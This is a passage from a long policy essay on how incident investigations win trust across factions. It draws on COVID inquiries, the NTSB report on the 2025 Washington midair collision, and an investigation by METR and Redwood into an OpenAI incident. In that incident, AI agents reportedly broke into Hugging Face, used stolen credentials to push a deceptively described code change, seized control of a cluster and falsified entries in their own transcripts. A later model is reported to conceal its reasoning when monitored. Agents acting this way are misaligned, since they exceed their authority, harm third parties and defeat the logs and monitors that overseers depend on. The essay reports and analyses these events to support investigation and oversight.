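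The parties agreed on more than one might expect. Both accepted that a laboratory accident was a legitimate possibility and not a conspiracy theory. Both condemned EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit that had passed federal money to a laboratory in Wuhan and failed to meet the terms of its grant. They also criticised a senior government scientist who had used private email to avoid records requests. These findings rested on emails, grant documents and testimony. Agreeing to them was a concession by the Democrats, who had defended most of the officials being criticised.

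The two parties disagreed about what the record could not settle. Republicans concluded that the virus had most likely come from a laboratory, that prolonged lockdowns had done enormous harm, and that Trump's travel restrictions had saved lives. The claim about travel restrictions is a counterfactual much like Hallett's, but from the opposite camp. Democrats answered that the investigation had not shown where the virus came from and had vilified scientists for political ends. Readers had no model or range of estimates to judge these claims by, so they had little to go on except party loyalty.

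### Sweden: a quick commission and a mixed verdict

Sweden kept most schools and businesses open in 2020 and relied mainly on voluntary advice. Its government appointed a commission that June, during the first wave, under Mats Melin, a former president of the country's highest administrative court. The commission held no British-style public hearings and finished in February 2022, before Hallett had heard any witnesses.

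They found that Sweden had failed to protect elderly people in care, and that the government should have taken charge and imposed tougher measures in February and March 2020. But they judged that relying mainly on advice had been fundamentally correct, because it let people keep more of their freedom than in many other countries. They did not base this verdict on an estimate of lives lost to delay.

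Supporters and opponents of the Swedish approach could both accept the report comfortably, and both quoted it. The commissioners also had an easier job than Hallett, because by 2022 Sweden's total excess deaths looked low by European standards, though it had lost many more people in 2020 than its Nordic neighbours.

The British and Swedish investigators reached opposite conclusions about whether a compulsory lockdown was necessary. Both could be right, since the countries differ in how people live and how far the virus had spread. But each endorsed its own country's basic choice and criticised only how late it came, which is a little suspicious. People may find it easiest to agree that acting sooner would have been better, because everyone can imagine their preferred measure arriving earlier.

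### The origin of the virus: when the evidence is missing

Investigators of the lockdowns had plenty of data about what happened but disagreed about what would have happened otherwise. The origin of the virus is a question about what actually happened, but investigators have not been able to get the evidence they need to answer it.

In early 2021 a team of international experts convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) spent four weeks in China and wrote a joint report with Chinese scientists. They ranked the possible routes, rating transmission from bats through another animal "likely to very likely" and a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely". The team had visited the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses, but had not audited it. They also had not received the full raw data on the earliest patients.

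The two sides had reached agreement by accepting a ranking that the evidence could not support, and objections came at once. The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the team had not examined the laboratory hypothesis thoroughly enough. Fourteen governments, including those of the United States and Britain, complained about delays and missing data. In May, 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that both explanations remained viable. Peter Ben Embarek, who had led the international team, later told Danish television that his Chinese colleagues had agreed to mention the laboratory only if the report did not recommend specific studies of it.

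The WHO then set up a permanent advisory group, which reported in June 2025. Its members thought that most of the available evidence favoured a natural origin. Many of the first known patients had links to a Wuhan market that sold live animals, for instance, and samples from its stalls contained both the virus and genetic traces of animals that can catch it. But they said that they could neither investigate nor exclude a laboratory accident, because China had not supplied what the WHO had asked for:

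- hundreds of genetic sequences from people infected early in the pandemic
- more detailed information about the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets
- information about the work and safety conditions at Wuhan's laboratories

This report did not end the argument. One member resigned shortly before publication, and three others asked to have their names removed. Two months earlier, the White House had replaced a government website about COVID with a page that drew on the House Republicans' report to argue for a laboratory leak. The advisory group's conclusion is still much better than the one from 2021, because people on both sides can accept that the published evidence leans towards a natural origin and that nobody has inspected the laboratory's records.

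Both sides are tempted to treat the gap as evidence. The House Republicans argued that proof of a natural origin would have surfaced by now if it existed, but that holds only if the Chinese authorities would have looked for such proof and published it. China's secrecy doesn't prove there was a leak either. A government that feared embarrassment would conceal a laboratory accident, but it might also conceal a dangerous trade in wild animals. If it would conceal either, its secrecy does little to show which one happened.

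An investigator who cannot get the evidence should therefore report which question remains open, which records would help answer it, and who has refused to provide them. METR and Redwood came close to this in August, when their warning about missing records led OpenAI to hand over more transcripts. China did not respond this way, so naming missing records will not always produce them. But it stops a company or government from using its own refusal to get a finding of "extremely unlikely", and it gives a later investigator with stronger powers a place to start.

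## What evidence an AI investigation needs and who may check it

Wreckage usually survives a plane crash, but a developer can delete the logs of an AI incident in a routine clear-out and may retire the model within months. Somebody therefore has to decide which records to keep for later investigators before anyone knows which will matter.

METR and Redwood had some of the evidence a full investigation would need. The right-hand column of the table comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

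| Evidence | Why an investigator needs it | What METR and Redwood had |
|---|---|---|
| **Activity logs** | To establish what each agent did, and in what order | About 1,300 transcripts, with no times for individual actions |
| **Records of the model's reasoning** | To tell a mistake from a deliberate breach of the rules | The full text for those transcripts |
| **System documentation** | To learn what the developer told the agent to do, and which safeguards were on | The task instructions, and some background on the main model that OpenAI cut from the published report |
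| **Tool information** | To learn what the agent could reach, and whether anything was broken | A copy of the message board, but no direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| **Training data** | To find out whether training rewarded similar behaviour | Nothing, because the terms excluded it |
| **The model itself** | To see whether it does the same thing again | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind most of the attack |
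| **Staff testimony** | To learn what people knew and why they carried on | Nine researchers, who discussed the agents and the data |

A developer that starts preserving evidence when it discovers an incident may be too late. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its data, and found evidence against its own agents only on 20 July. OpenAI copied the message board that day. By then agents had gained administrator control of the cluster that ran the board, so they could have deleted or rewritten messages. METR thinks tampering is unlikely because it never saw an agent succeed at it, but it had no transcripts from those last days to check. As agents create records, developers should send them to storage that neither the agents nor the staff can alter.

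### Three groups of causes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) links each kind of record to the causes it could reveal. It borrows from aviation, where investigators trace an accident from the pilot's mistake back to the supervision and organisation behind it.

System factors are features of an agent that stay the same from one use to the next. They include its training data and feedback, the methods that adjusted the model, the developer's standing instructions, and the scaffolding, the ordinary code that connects a model to its tools. Contextual factors belong to the particular job, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a misleading web page. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. These errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, but system and contextual factors help to produce them.

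Suppose an AI agent orders medicines for a chain of pharmacies. One night it buys forty times as much insulin as the chain needs, and other pharmacies in the region run short for three days. The stock database was down for maintenance and had returned blanks, which the agent read as zeros.

The investigators find two system factors. The developer's feedback had penalised empty shelves much more heavily than overstocking, and the scaffolding cut off the end of long error messages, including the sentence about maintenance. The contextual factors are the blanks and the chain's failure to set a spending limit. The cognitive error was to treat a blank as a zero. It may have been worse than that, because the agent remarked in its reasoning that the order looked very large.

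Investigators would need several records to establish all this. The activity log shows the blanks, the database company's records show the maintenance, and the scaffolding code shows why the warning never arrived. Only the reasoning text shows whether the agent never noticed the problem or noticed it and ordered anyway. Investigators could then run the model again with the full error message to see whether that alone would have prevented the order.

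The framework suits rival factions fairly well because a finding in one group doesn't exclude findings in the others, and each group suggests a repair by a different party. Ezell and colleagues admit that the groups can overlap. For example, the penalty for empty shelves is a feature of the system, but it also defines the task, so the developer and the pharmacy chain could argue about which group it belongs in. None of the three groups covers the developer's managers, so an investigator who wanted to know why somebody ignored an alarm would need a fourth.

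Training records may be the hardest of these to interpret, even for the people who made them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, and OpenAI could afterwards say only that they "may have played a part". An outsider who had a list of the changes but could not test them would have learned even less.

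### What METR asked for and what it got

In late July 2026, just before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published a list of the access that a thorough investigation requires. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, outside researchers should be able to do the following:

- run every model involved, and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
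- read complete transcripts, or use the test environments to reconstruct what happened
- interview staff
- search the training data with AI classifiers (models instructed to label each record), for instance to count how often similar incidents occurred in training

For a still deeper investigation, METR suggested ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changes. It acknowledged that all this could take weeks or months.

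The search of training data matters most to the factions. Ro Khanna blames reinforcement learning for the breach, while Neil Chilson blames the people who set up the test. A search could show whether training rewarded agents for getting round obstacles, which would support Khanna, or seldom did, which would help Chilson. OpenAI's terms excluded this question, so both men can keep their views without contradicting the report.

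The researchers could not run the main model, either. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that OpenAI's own researchers could not use it. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just broken into another company. But a future investigator could still run the model in a sealed facility if OpenAI keeps the encrypted file and the key.

The transcripts also had gaps. The researchers repeated their tracing test on the final set, again with 100 random messages from the board, and found where 93 of them were written. They could identify the likely agent but not the action for another six, and could not trace the last one. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 97%.

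Another weakness is that the researchers found falsified entries in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. They expect the real number to be somewhat higher because their search missed some cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board. Skilful tampering would be harder to detect than the small tests they found, but they argue that agents would have gone through intermediate stages first, and that the researchers would probably have noticed some of these. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on the same incomplete transcripts.

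Investigators should compare an agent's transcript with records the agent could not reach, such as the victim's server logs or a cloud provider's bills. If two such records agree, a sceptic has to suppose that somebody altered both.

Future investigators may have less of a model's reasoning to read. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it disclosed that the model was "less monitorable" than its predecessors and showed signs of concealing its reasoning when it was aware of monitoring. Blumenthal pointed this out six days later and asked whether design changes that move some of a model's reasoning out of readable text would affect record-keeping. If they do, investigators will depend more on running the model. OpenAI did not allow this in August for the model that mattered most.

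### Analysis by a model that took part in the attack

Most of the transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments a model reads). Even at one million tokens each, reading them all would have taken one person more than thirty years of full-time work. The three researchers had six days on site, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack.

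These analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages and made several errors that the researchers did not catch for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

Sol's charitable summaries are more worrying, because readers are less likely to notice them. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked a second analysis agent to review the episode, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR saw no evidence that Sol had lied, but was not confident that it would have detected a lie. It also thought that a competent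 person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

The researchers had little choice, and they disclosed all this themselves. Casar promptly used the disclosure against the report, telling OpenAI that its own investigators could not rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis. An honest list of limitations will always give opponents something to quote, but leaving it out would have been worse, because someone would eventually have asked which model did the reading.

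A second model from another company could repeat the analysis. OpenAI would object to sending its transcripts to Anthropic or Google, but investigators could use an open-weight model, which they can run on their own machines. Two separate searches also make it possible to estimate what both have missed. Suppose a second model found 90 altered transcripts, and 72 of them were among the 96 that Sol had found. Sol would have caught 72 out of 90, or 80%, of the cases that the other model found. If it caught 80% of all the cases, then

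total = 96 ÷ 0.8 = 120

The two models together would have found 114 of these, leaving about six. This estimate assumes the models make unrelated mistakes. In practice both would probably miss the subtlest cases, so the true total would be higher. People should therefore still read a random sample of the transcripts.

### Letting a doubtful reader check the work

In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the commenter who refused to call the report independent also said that, to be believed, OpenAI should give a neutral third party the access that the NTSB has and control over the text of its own report. Few readers could use such access themselves, but a faction can believe a report if someone it trusts was able to check it.

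Someone other than the developer needs to hold the records. A court-appointed custodian or a national laboratory could take copies on the first day without reading them. The developer would publish a hash of each file, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. Years later, anyone who received the file could recalculate the hash and check that it matched the published one. Hashes can't reveal tampering that happened before the deposit, which is another reason to store records automatically.

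Neutral custody would also let outsiders repeat the developer's experiments. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI replayed the July events through its new monitoring software, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This is encouraging, but engineers who know what an attack looked like can easily build a monitor that catches it. An outsider with the same records could check how many false alarms the monitor raises on ordinary days.

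The NTSB's public docket is the obvious model for publishing evidence, but an AI docket would have to leave out much more, so it should list every record it omits and why. American courts often require something similar of government agencies that withhold documents under the Freedom of Information Act. METR and Redwood marked their redactions, but usually gave no more explanation than intellectual property. In one case, the researchers calculated that restarts of the agents' software had wiped out 7.5% of the agents' activity on the message board, then decided this was too high and settled on 3–4%. OpenAI redacted the reasons for the reduction, so readers can't check the lower figure.

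Developers have secrets worth protecting. A competitor could learn how OpenAI trains its models from the number of agents in a test and how often their software restarts. Publishing a complete record of the attack would also help future attackers and harm some of the victims again, and it might expose passwords and personal data belonging to people who had nothing to do with the incident.

Reviewers could see the full record on behalf of people who can't. In software patent cases, American courts let a company's rival send experts to read its source code on an isolated computer, and forbid them to use it outside the case. An AI investigation could let each faction choose a reviewer, give every reviewer security clearance, and have them state publicly whether the hidden material supports each finding. For example, a reviewer could write that the redacted reasons for the 3–4% figure were sound,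 without revealing anything else. The 9/11 Commission did something similar when it sent one reader from each side to see the president's intelligence briefings.

Whoever grants the clearance could still block a reviewer they disliked, so each refusal should come with a written reason and a right of appeal. Trade secrets about AI models become outdated quickly, so the custodian could release redacted technical details after two years unless the developer showed that they were still sensitive. The custodian could keep personal data sealed or delete it.

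Air pollution research offers a precedent. In the 1990s a Harvard study of six American cities linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths, and the Environmental Protection Agency relied on it to tighten its limits. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data, but Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality. So Harvard agreed to give the data to the Health Effects Institute, a nonprofit that the agency and the motor industry fund jointly. A new team audited the study, reproduced its main result almost exactly, and tried other statistical methods. In 2000 the team broadly confirmed the study's findings.

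This check was about as good as anyone could design, but it did not end the dispute. Opponents kept demanding the raw data for two more decades, and in 2018 the agency itself proposed to restrict its use of studies whose data were not public. But opponents could no longer argue that nobody independent had seen the evidence. A cleared reviewer is likely to have the same effect in an AI investigation, persuading people who were unsure and leaving committed opponents with a weaker case.

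Investigators can help by stating how confident they are in each finding. METR often does this in words, and it sometimes shows how much a figure depends on a definition. For example, it reports that at least 20% of the agents expressed clear interest in altering their transcripts, but that looser criteria had earlier produced estimates of about 50%.

Investigators should also publish dissent, as the Rogers Commission did with Feynman's appendix on the shuttle. A reviewer who rejects a finding should have to identify the record that they think contradicts it. Other reviewers could then check that record, and if the reviewer couldn't name one, everyone could see that the objection was weak.

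### Agreeing on the test before seeing the result

All these practices let people check an investigation after somebody else has designed it, whereas joint fact-finding lets the opponents help design it. Mediators developed the method for environmental disputes, such as those over a dam or a polluted site. The parties agree on the questions, choose experts together, and settle which data and methods they will accept before any results arrive. A party that dislikes the answer then has to explain what is wrong with a method it approved. Much of the evidence that this works comes from case studies by people who practise it, and successes are more likely to be published than failures.

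Adversarial collaboration applies a similar idea to scientific disputes. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who promoted the method, reported with Angus Deaton in 2010 that day-to-day happiness stops rising above an income of about $75,000. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found that it keeps rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with another psychologist, Barbara Mellers, as referee. In 2023 they concluded that happiness does level off, but only among the unhappiest fifth or so of people. Neither man faced a lawsuit over the answer, as the parties to an AI investigation may.

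The method has had less success with AI. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 22 people who disagreed about the danger spent weeks discussing it. Neither group moved much towards the other. At the end, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. The participants also looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that might change their minds, but expected one of the best to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

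Before an incident investigator reruns a test, a researcher who fears loss of control of AI and a sceptic could each write down how many of 100 reruns they expect to produce an attack if the test contains no impossible tasks. They could also agree on what counts as an attack and who does the counting. Whoever's prediction was further off would find the result hard to dismiss. They might still disagree about the larger danger by 2100, but the investigator doesn't have to settle that, and the report could record a finding that both had helped to test. To do these reruns for the Hugging Face breach, they would need the research model that OpenAI has locked away.

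### Staff who talk to investigators

Some evidence exists only in people's memories and private messages. Constantin describes a letter that twenty House Democrats, led by Casar, sent to OpenAI on 29 October. Citing *The New York Times*, they wrote that months before the breach, two employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives had replied that tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time. The Democrats complained that OpenAI's August reply to Casar had not mentioned the exchange. If the account is right, it largely explains why nobody stopped the tests, and it would not have appeared in any agent's transcript.

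The letter was mainly about OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 9 October, OpenAI said it had parted ways with them the week before, after "a thorough investigation" found that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

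The researchers give a different account in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak recalls being told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and replies that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, they state that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company.

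OpenAI reportedly fired three safety researchers after checking their personal phones and finding that they had switched on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outside investigators of the breach. The company suspected them of leaking model designs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). It had some reason to be nervous, because police had earlier arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met.

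People use disappearing messages to hide leaks, but also to protect ordinary privacy, so the setting alone proves little. To judge which account is right, outsiders would need to read the messages, some of which may no longer exist. It is also unclear whether the chats had anything to do with the Hugging Face investigation. But an employee at any AI company who reads about the case will probably hesitate to answer an outside investigator's questions frankly. The three researchers said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

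California's SB 53 would not clearly have protected them. It forbids retaliation against certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. METR is a private nonprofit, so it is not on that list. Legislators could add state-approved investigators. They could also give employees who lose their jobs after speaking to one a quick hearing before someone other than their employer.

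A developer that invites outsiders in could also prevent much of the confusion. Before the first interview, it would sign a letter naming the staff who may talk, the subjects they may discuss and the secrets they must leave out. Interviews and messages would go through one channel, and the custodian would keep a sealed copy. If the company later accused someone of leaking, or an employee accused the company of retaliation, a judge could open the copy and check what was said. Some staff would hesitate to speak on a recorded channel, so they would also need a confidential way to reach a public authority.

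## Whether accepted findings change policy

A report that every faction accepts changes policy only if somebody acts on it. The midair collision over Washington on 29 January 2025 is a good test of whether that happens, since hardly anyone disputed how the collision occurred. An Army Black Hawk helicopter on a training flight collided with an American Airlines jet approaching Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft.

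### What the NTSB found over Washington

Aircraft near busy American airports must carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position, but they don't have to carry ADS-B In, which receives those broadcasts and warns pilots about nearby traffic. The jet had no ADS-B In. The helicopter was flying with ADS-B Out switched off for security reasons, and ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) reports that the helicopter's ADS-B Out would not have worked anyway.

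The NTSB released its final report on 17 February 2026. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) summarises the causes as flawed airspace design, the FAA's failure to act on known risks, and poor coordination between military and civilian aviation. Investigators had counted 85 near misses in the three years before the crash, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025).

The board made 74 findings and 50 recommendations, and published more than 19,000 pages of evidence in its public docket. It also ran a simulation, described in a news release by the NTSB (2026), in which ADS-B In would have given the jet's pilots a first alert 59 seconds before the collision and a second at 35 seconds. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, has said that the collision would not have happened if both aircraft had carried the equipment. Her claim goes a little further than the simulation because it assumes the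 pilots would have reacted correctly, though almost a minute would have given them plenty of time to do so.

### One vote short

The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, before the final report came out. The bill would have required ADS-B In and restricted the military's freedom to fly without broadcasting. The Pentagon endorsed it, then withdrew its support just before the House voted. A Pentagon spokesman cited "unresolved budgetary burdens and operational security risks" but did not specify them, according to OPB's *U.S. House rejects aviation safety bill after Pentagon abruptly withdraws support* (2026).

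On 24 February the House voted 264 to 133 in favour of the bill. House leaders had used a fast-track procedure that requires two-thirds of the votes, or 265 out of 397, so the bill failed by one vote.

The airlines' trade group, the military and the main associations of private and business pilots preferred a rival House bill, the ALERT Act. Funk (2026) explains in *Bill on NTSB-recommended aircraft locator systems fails in the House* that this bill covered many more of the failures the NTSB had identified. But it required the FAA to study which warning technology would be best before mandating any. Its supporters could fairly say that a law about one device would not change the helicopter routes or controllers' training.

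They also worried about cost. American Airlines had equipped more than 300 of its Airbus jets for about $50,000 each, and a private pilot can buy a portable receiver for about $400. Nobody could give a total for the whole fleet because manufacturers had not yet designed systems for every aircraft. Small-plane owners also disliked being easy to track. By contrast, AAAE's *Airport Alert* (2026), a bulletin from the airport executives' association, reports that airports opposed a clause in the House bill that would stop them using ADS-B data to charge landing fees.

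Someone could accept the NTSB's whole account of the crash and still raise any of these objections. A general could still want some flights to stay hidden, and a Cessna owner could still not want to pay.

### How the House bill changed

Two days after the vote, the NTSB's members told the House committees that they could not support the ALERT Act as written. They also published a comparison of the bill with their recommendations. The committees' leaders then met with the board over several weeks and rewrote the bill to require ADS-B In. The NTSB's *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026) said that the revised text would require the FAA and the military to take actions that, "when completed, would address our recommendations". The House passed the revised bill in April by 396 votes to 10.

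Most of the victims' families still would not endorse the House bill. They wanted Congress to write deadlines into the law because they feared a long rulemaking would give every opponent another chance to cause delay (Funk 2026, *NTSB supports revised House aviation safety bill*). They also argued that some of the technology the bill relied on was not ready to install, so airlines would ask for waivers and Congress would grant them (CBS News, *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*). The Senate's negotiators, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Maria Cantwell, also thought the requirement was too weak.

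By late July the two houses had not agreed. Homendy complained in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (2026) that "we are no closer today" to closing many of the gaps. Even without a new law, the FAA had taken steps to keep helicopters and planes apart around Reagan airport and had barred controllers from relying solely on pilots to see and avoid each other, according to Hays Post's *After deadly crash of plane from Kansas, Congress agrees to safety changes* (2026).

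On 7 December 2026, congressional leaders announced a compromise on the ROTOR Act, which they expected to attach to a large year-end bill. Neither house had yet voted on it. The terms, set out in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026), gave each of the main groups something.

| Group | Objection to the earlier bills | What the compromise offers |
|---|---|---|
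| **Pentagon** | Cost and secrecy | Special missions may still fly without broadcasting, but routine and training flights may not |
| **Aircraft owners** | Cost of new equipment | Until 31 December 2031 to install it, the same date as in the Senate's bill |
| **Families** | No firm deadlines | A date in the law, and annual reviews of the exemptions |

The NTSB first recommended this equipment in 2008. If Congress passes the compromise and aircraft owners meet the deadline, the equipment will be in place almost seven years after the crash.

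That date also limits how much credit the investigation deserves. The main remedy was already 17 years old when the aircraft collided, and the Senate passed its bill before the board had finished. The crash and the families' campaign probably did more than the final report to put the remedy before Congress. But the board's influence on the House bill is easy to trace by comparing the text before and after the board's letter. A temporary commission could have done the same only if it had kept its members together after reporting.

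The NTSB doesn't have to show that a recommendation is worth its cost, but the FAA usually has to when it writes a rule. The FAA may therefore accept the investigators' findings and still decline to act because it can't justify the cost.

### How often governments carry out recommendations

The NTSB has long said that recipients act acceptably on roughly four in five of its recommendations. That rate is impressive, but it counts a corrected manual the same as new equipment for a whole fleet, and the recommendations that take 17 years to carry out are the expensive ones.

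Britain has less data, because nobody systematically tracked what happened to inquiries' recommendations. The Institute for Government found in 2017 that parliamentary committees had fully followed up only six of the 68 public inquiries held since 1990. A House of Lords committee reviewed the system in September 2024 and concluded, according to Wired-Gov's *Parliamentary Committees and Public Enquiries*, that too many inquiries were failing, chiefly because the government doesn't have to act on a report or explain why it rejects a recommendation. The inquiry can't press the government either, because it ceases to exist on the day it reports.

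An earlier Lords committee had examined the same law in 2014, and successive governments had failed to carry out its recommendations. The new committee called this "inexcusable", according to 5 Essex Chambers' *What’s on the horizon for the conduct of Public Inquiries?* (2024).

The government replied in February 2025. The committee's chair, Lord Norton, said that ministers had agreed with all the principal recommendations, but he warned that much depended on the details (UK Parliament's *Government response to House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* (2025)). His caution was reasonable after what had happened to the 2014 report. Agreeing with a recommendation is much easier for ministers than finding the money and parliamentary time to carry it out.

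In *Public Inquiries, Policy Learning, and the Threat of Future Crises* (2018), the political scientist Alastair Stark compared four inquiries held after crises in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, and concluded that governments learn more from inquiries than critics suppose. Four cases are too few to establish how often this happens, and the countries all have similar parliamentary systems. But Stark's work is a useful warning against judging an inquiry by the number of its recommendations that are adopted. Officials may change how they work without adopting a recommendation as written, and a government can carry out a bad recommendation in full.

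### Making somebody answer

The simplest way to follow up a report is to require its recipients to respond. American law requires the transportation secretary to reply in writing within 90 days to each NTSB recommendation addressed to the department, and to explain any refusal. In England and Wales, an organisation that receives a coroner's report on preventing future deaths normally has 56 days to reply. These duties make it harder to ignore a report, but they can't force recipients to act on it, and the FAA declined for years to require ADS-B In under the American rule.

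A public tracker lets outsiders see what became of each promise. The Grenfell panel wanted the law to require one, with the government's reasons for rejecting any recommendation and an annual report to Parliament. The government agreed to publish an online record for inquiries since 2024. The usefulness of such a record depends on how it defines "done", because it will overstate progress if ministers can mark a recommendation complete when they have only accepted it "in principle".

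Somebody also has to check whether the changes worked. The Lords committee proposed a parliamentary committee for this. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) describes how the Washington compromise gives the job to several bodies outside the FAA. Congress's auditors would compare how often agencies used the military exemption before and after the reform, and the transportation department's inspector general would audit the FAA's oversight. An audit like this could reveal that agencies were still flying as they had before the rule changed.

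Nobody has an equivalent duty after the Hugging Face breach. METR and Redwood completed the investigation they had agreed on with OpenAI, but the agreement did not make them permanent inspectors. OpenAI says it has improved its monitoring, but no public body has to test the new monitor in a year.

### Bills after the Hugging Face breach

Congress was working on AI before the breach. Less than two months earlier, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had presented a plan for managing the risks of advanced models. In June, Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had introduced a bill on incident reporting.

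On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Moran and the California Democrat Ted Lieu announced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), the homeland security secretary could order a developer to slow or shut down a model that the government considered too dangerous. Possible triggers include a loss of control, an attempt by a model to hide its abilities or evade shutdown, and conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage. The bill would apply to companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue, and fines could reach $20 million a day.

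Lieu argued that systems that can resist human intervention need an off switch, and that the government needs clear authority to use it. Moran said the bill was compatible with progress because people would keep control of what they built.

Opponents have serious reasons too. One official would gain the power to interrupt a service that hospitals and businesses rely on, perhaps because of a false alarm. Foreign customers might also buy elsewhere if Washington could switch off their software. Politico reported that other governments were already uneasy about American control over the models they use, and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had told diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch".

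The facts of the breach also weaken the case for this remedy. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, a week after the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The secretary could not have ordered a shutdown that week, because nobody knew which model to shut down. The bill's requirement to report incidents would help only if developers noticed them sooner.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, from the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, is much milder. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a year to write standards for organisations that use AI agents. The standards would cover keeping an inventory of agents, checking what each one does, and logging its actions in a form that nobody can alter. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* reports that most organisations could ignore the standards, although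 the bill would push federal contractors to meet them. Several security companies support it. A supporter of stricter rules would object that only careful firms will follow voluntary standards. The bill's defenders could answer that NIST can revise a standard much faster than Congress can amend a law.

In the Senate, the Republican leader John Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar negotiated over a broader bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of the talks in September. The bill would legally require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block an unsafe release, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. Developers would probably welcome one national rule, but states with stricter laws would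 lose them.

Cruz described the work as concerning biological and nuclear threats, which had nothing to do with the Hugging Face breach. On the day a voluntary accord was signed, Cruz also blocked a bill to create an AI Safety Board. Opponents of a new board can argue that it would duplicate existing agencies, slow American firms in their race with China, and set rules for a technology that will soon have changed. They can point to the accord as a quicker alternative. Supporters can answer that a company may leave a voluntary accord when it becomes inconvenient, and that the next investigators would again need an invitation.

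No bill had become law by early December. Any that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control. Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote. But they will need some Republican votes to reach the 60 that most Senate bills require, and President Trump can veto any bill that passes.

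### Which event moved policy

The METR and Redwood investigation can't have influenced the Kill Switch Act, because the sponsors announced the bill six days before the investigators agreed their terms. Lieu cited OpenAI's disclosure and earlier White House restrictions on new models. The sponsors had probably written much of the bill before they heard about Hugging Face, since two days is very little time to draft one.

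It is harder to tell whether the findings influenced the Stop Rogue AI Act. Its clause on tamper-proof logs would address the investigators' finding that agents had falsified entries in their own records, but security engineers recommended such logs long before AI agents were widely known. Gottheimer's stated purpose was to help companies find out which agents were on their networks and who was behind them, which is a different problem from falsified records.

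| Possible influence | Evidence so far | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| **Concerns older than the breach** | Obernolte, Trahan and Moran had already made proposals | Drafts of the later bills from before 21 July |
| **OpenAI's first disclosure** | Lieu cited it two days later | Changes to those drafts between 21 and 23 July |
| **The reports of 26 August** | The clause on tamper-proof logs fits one finding | A dated draft or staff memo that added the clause because of that finding |
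| **Later events** | Axios connects the Stop Rogue AI Act to several incidents; the election changed who sets the agenda | Members who changed their position, and the reasons they gave |

The best evidence that the investigation influenced policy would be a provision that nobody would have thought of without it. A rule about impossible test tasks or dismissed alarms would suggest such influence, because the reports of 26 August drew attention to both. Neither House bill contains such a rule, judging by Politico's and Axios's descriptions.

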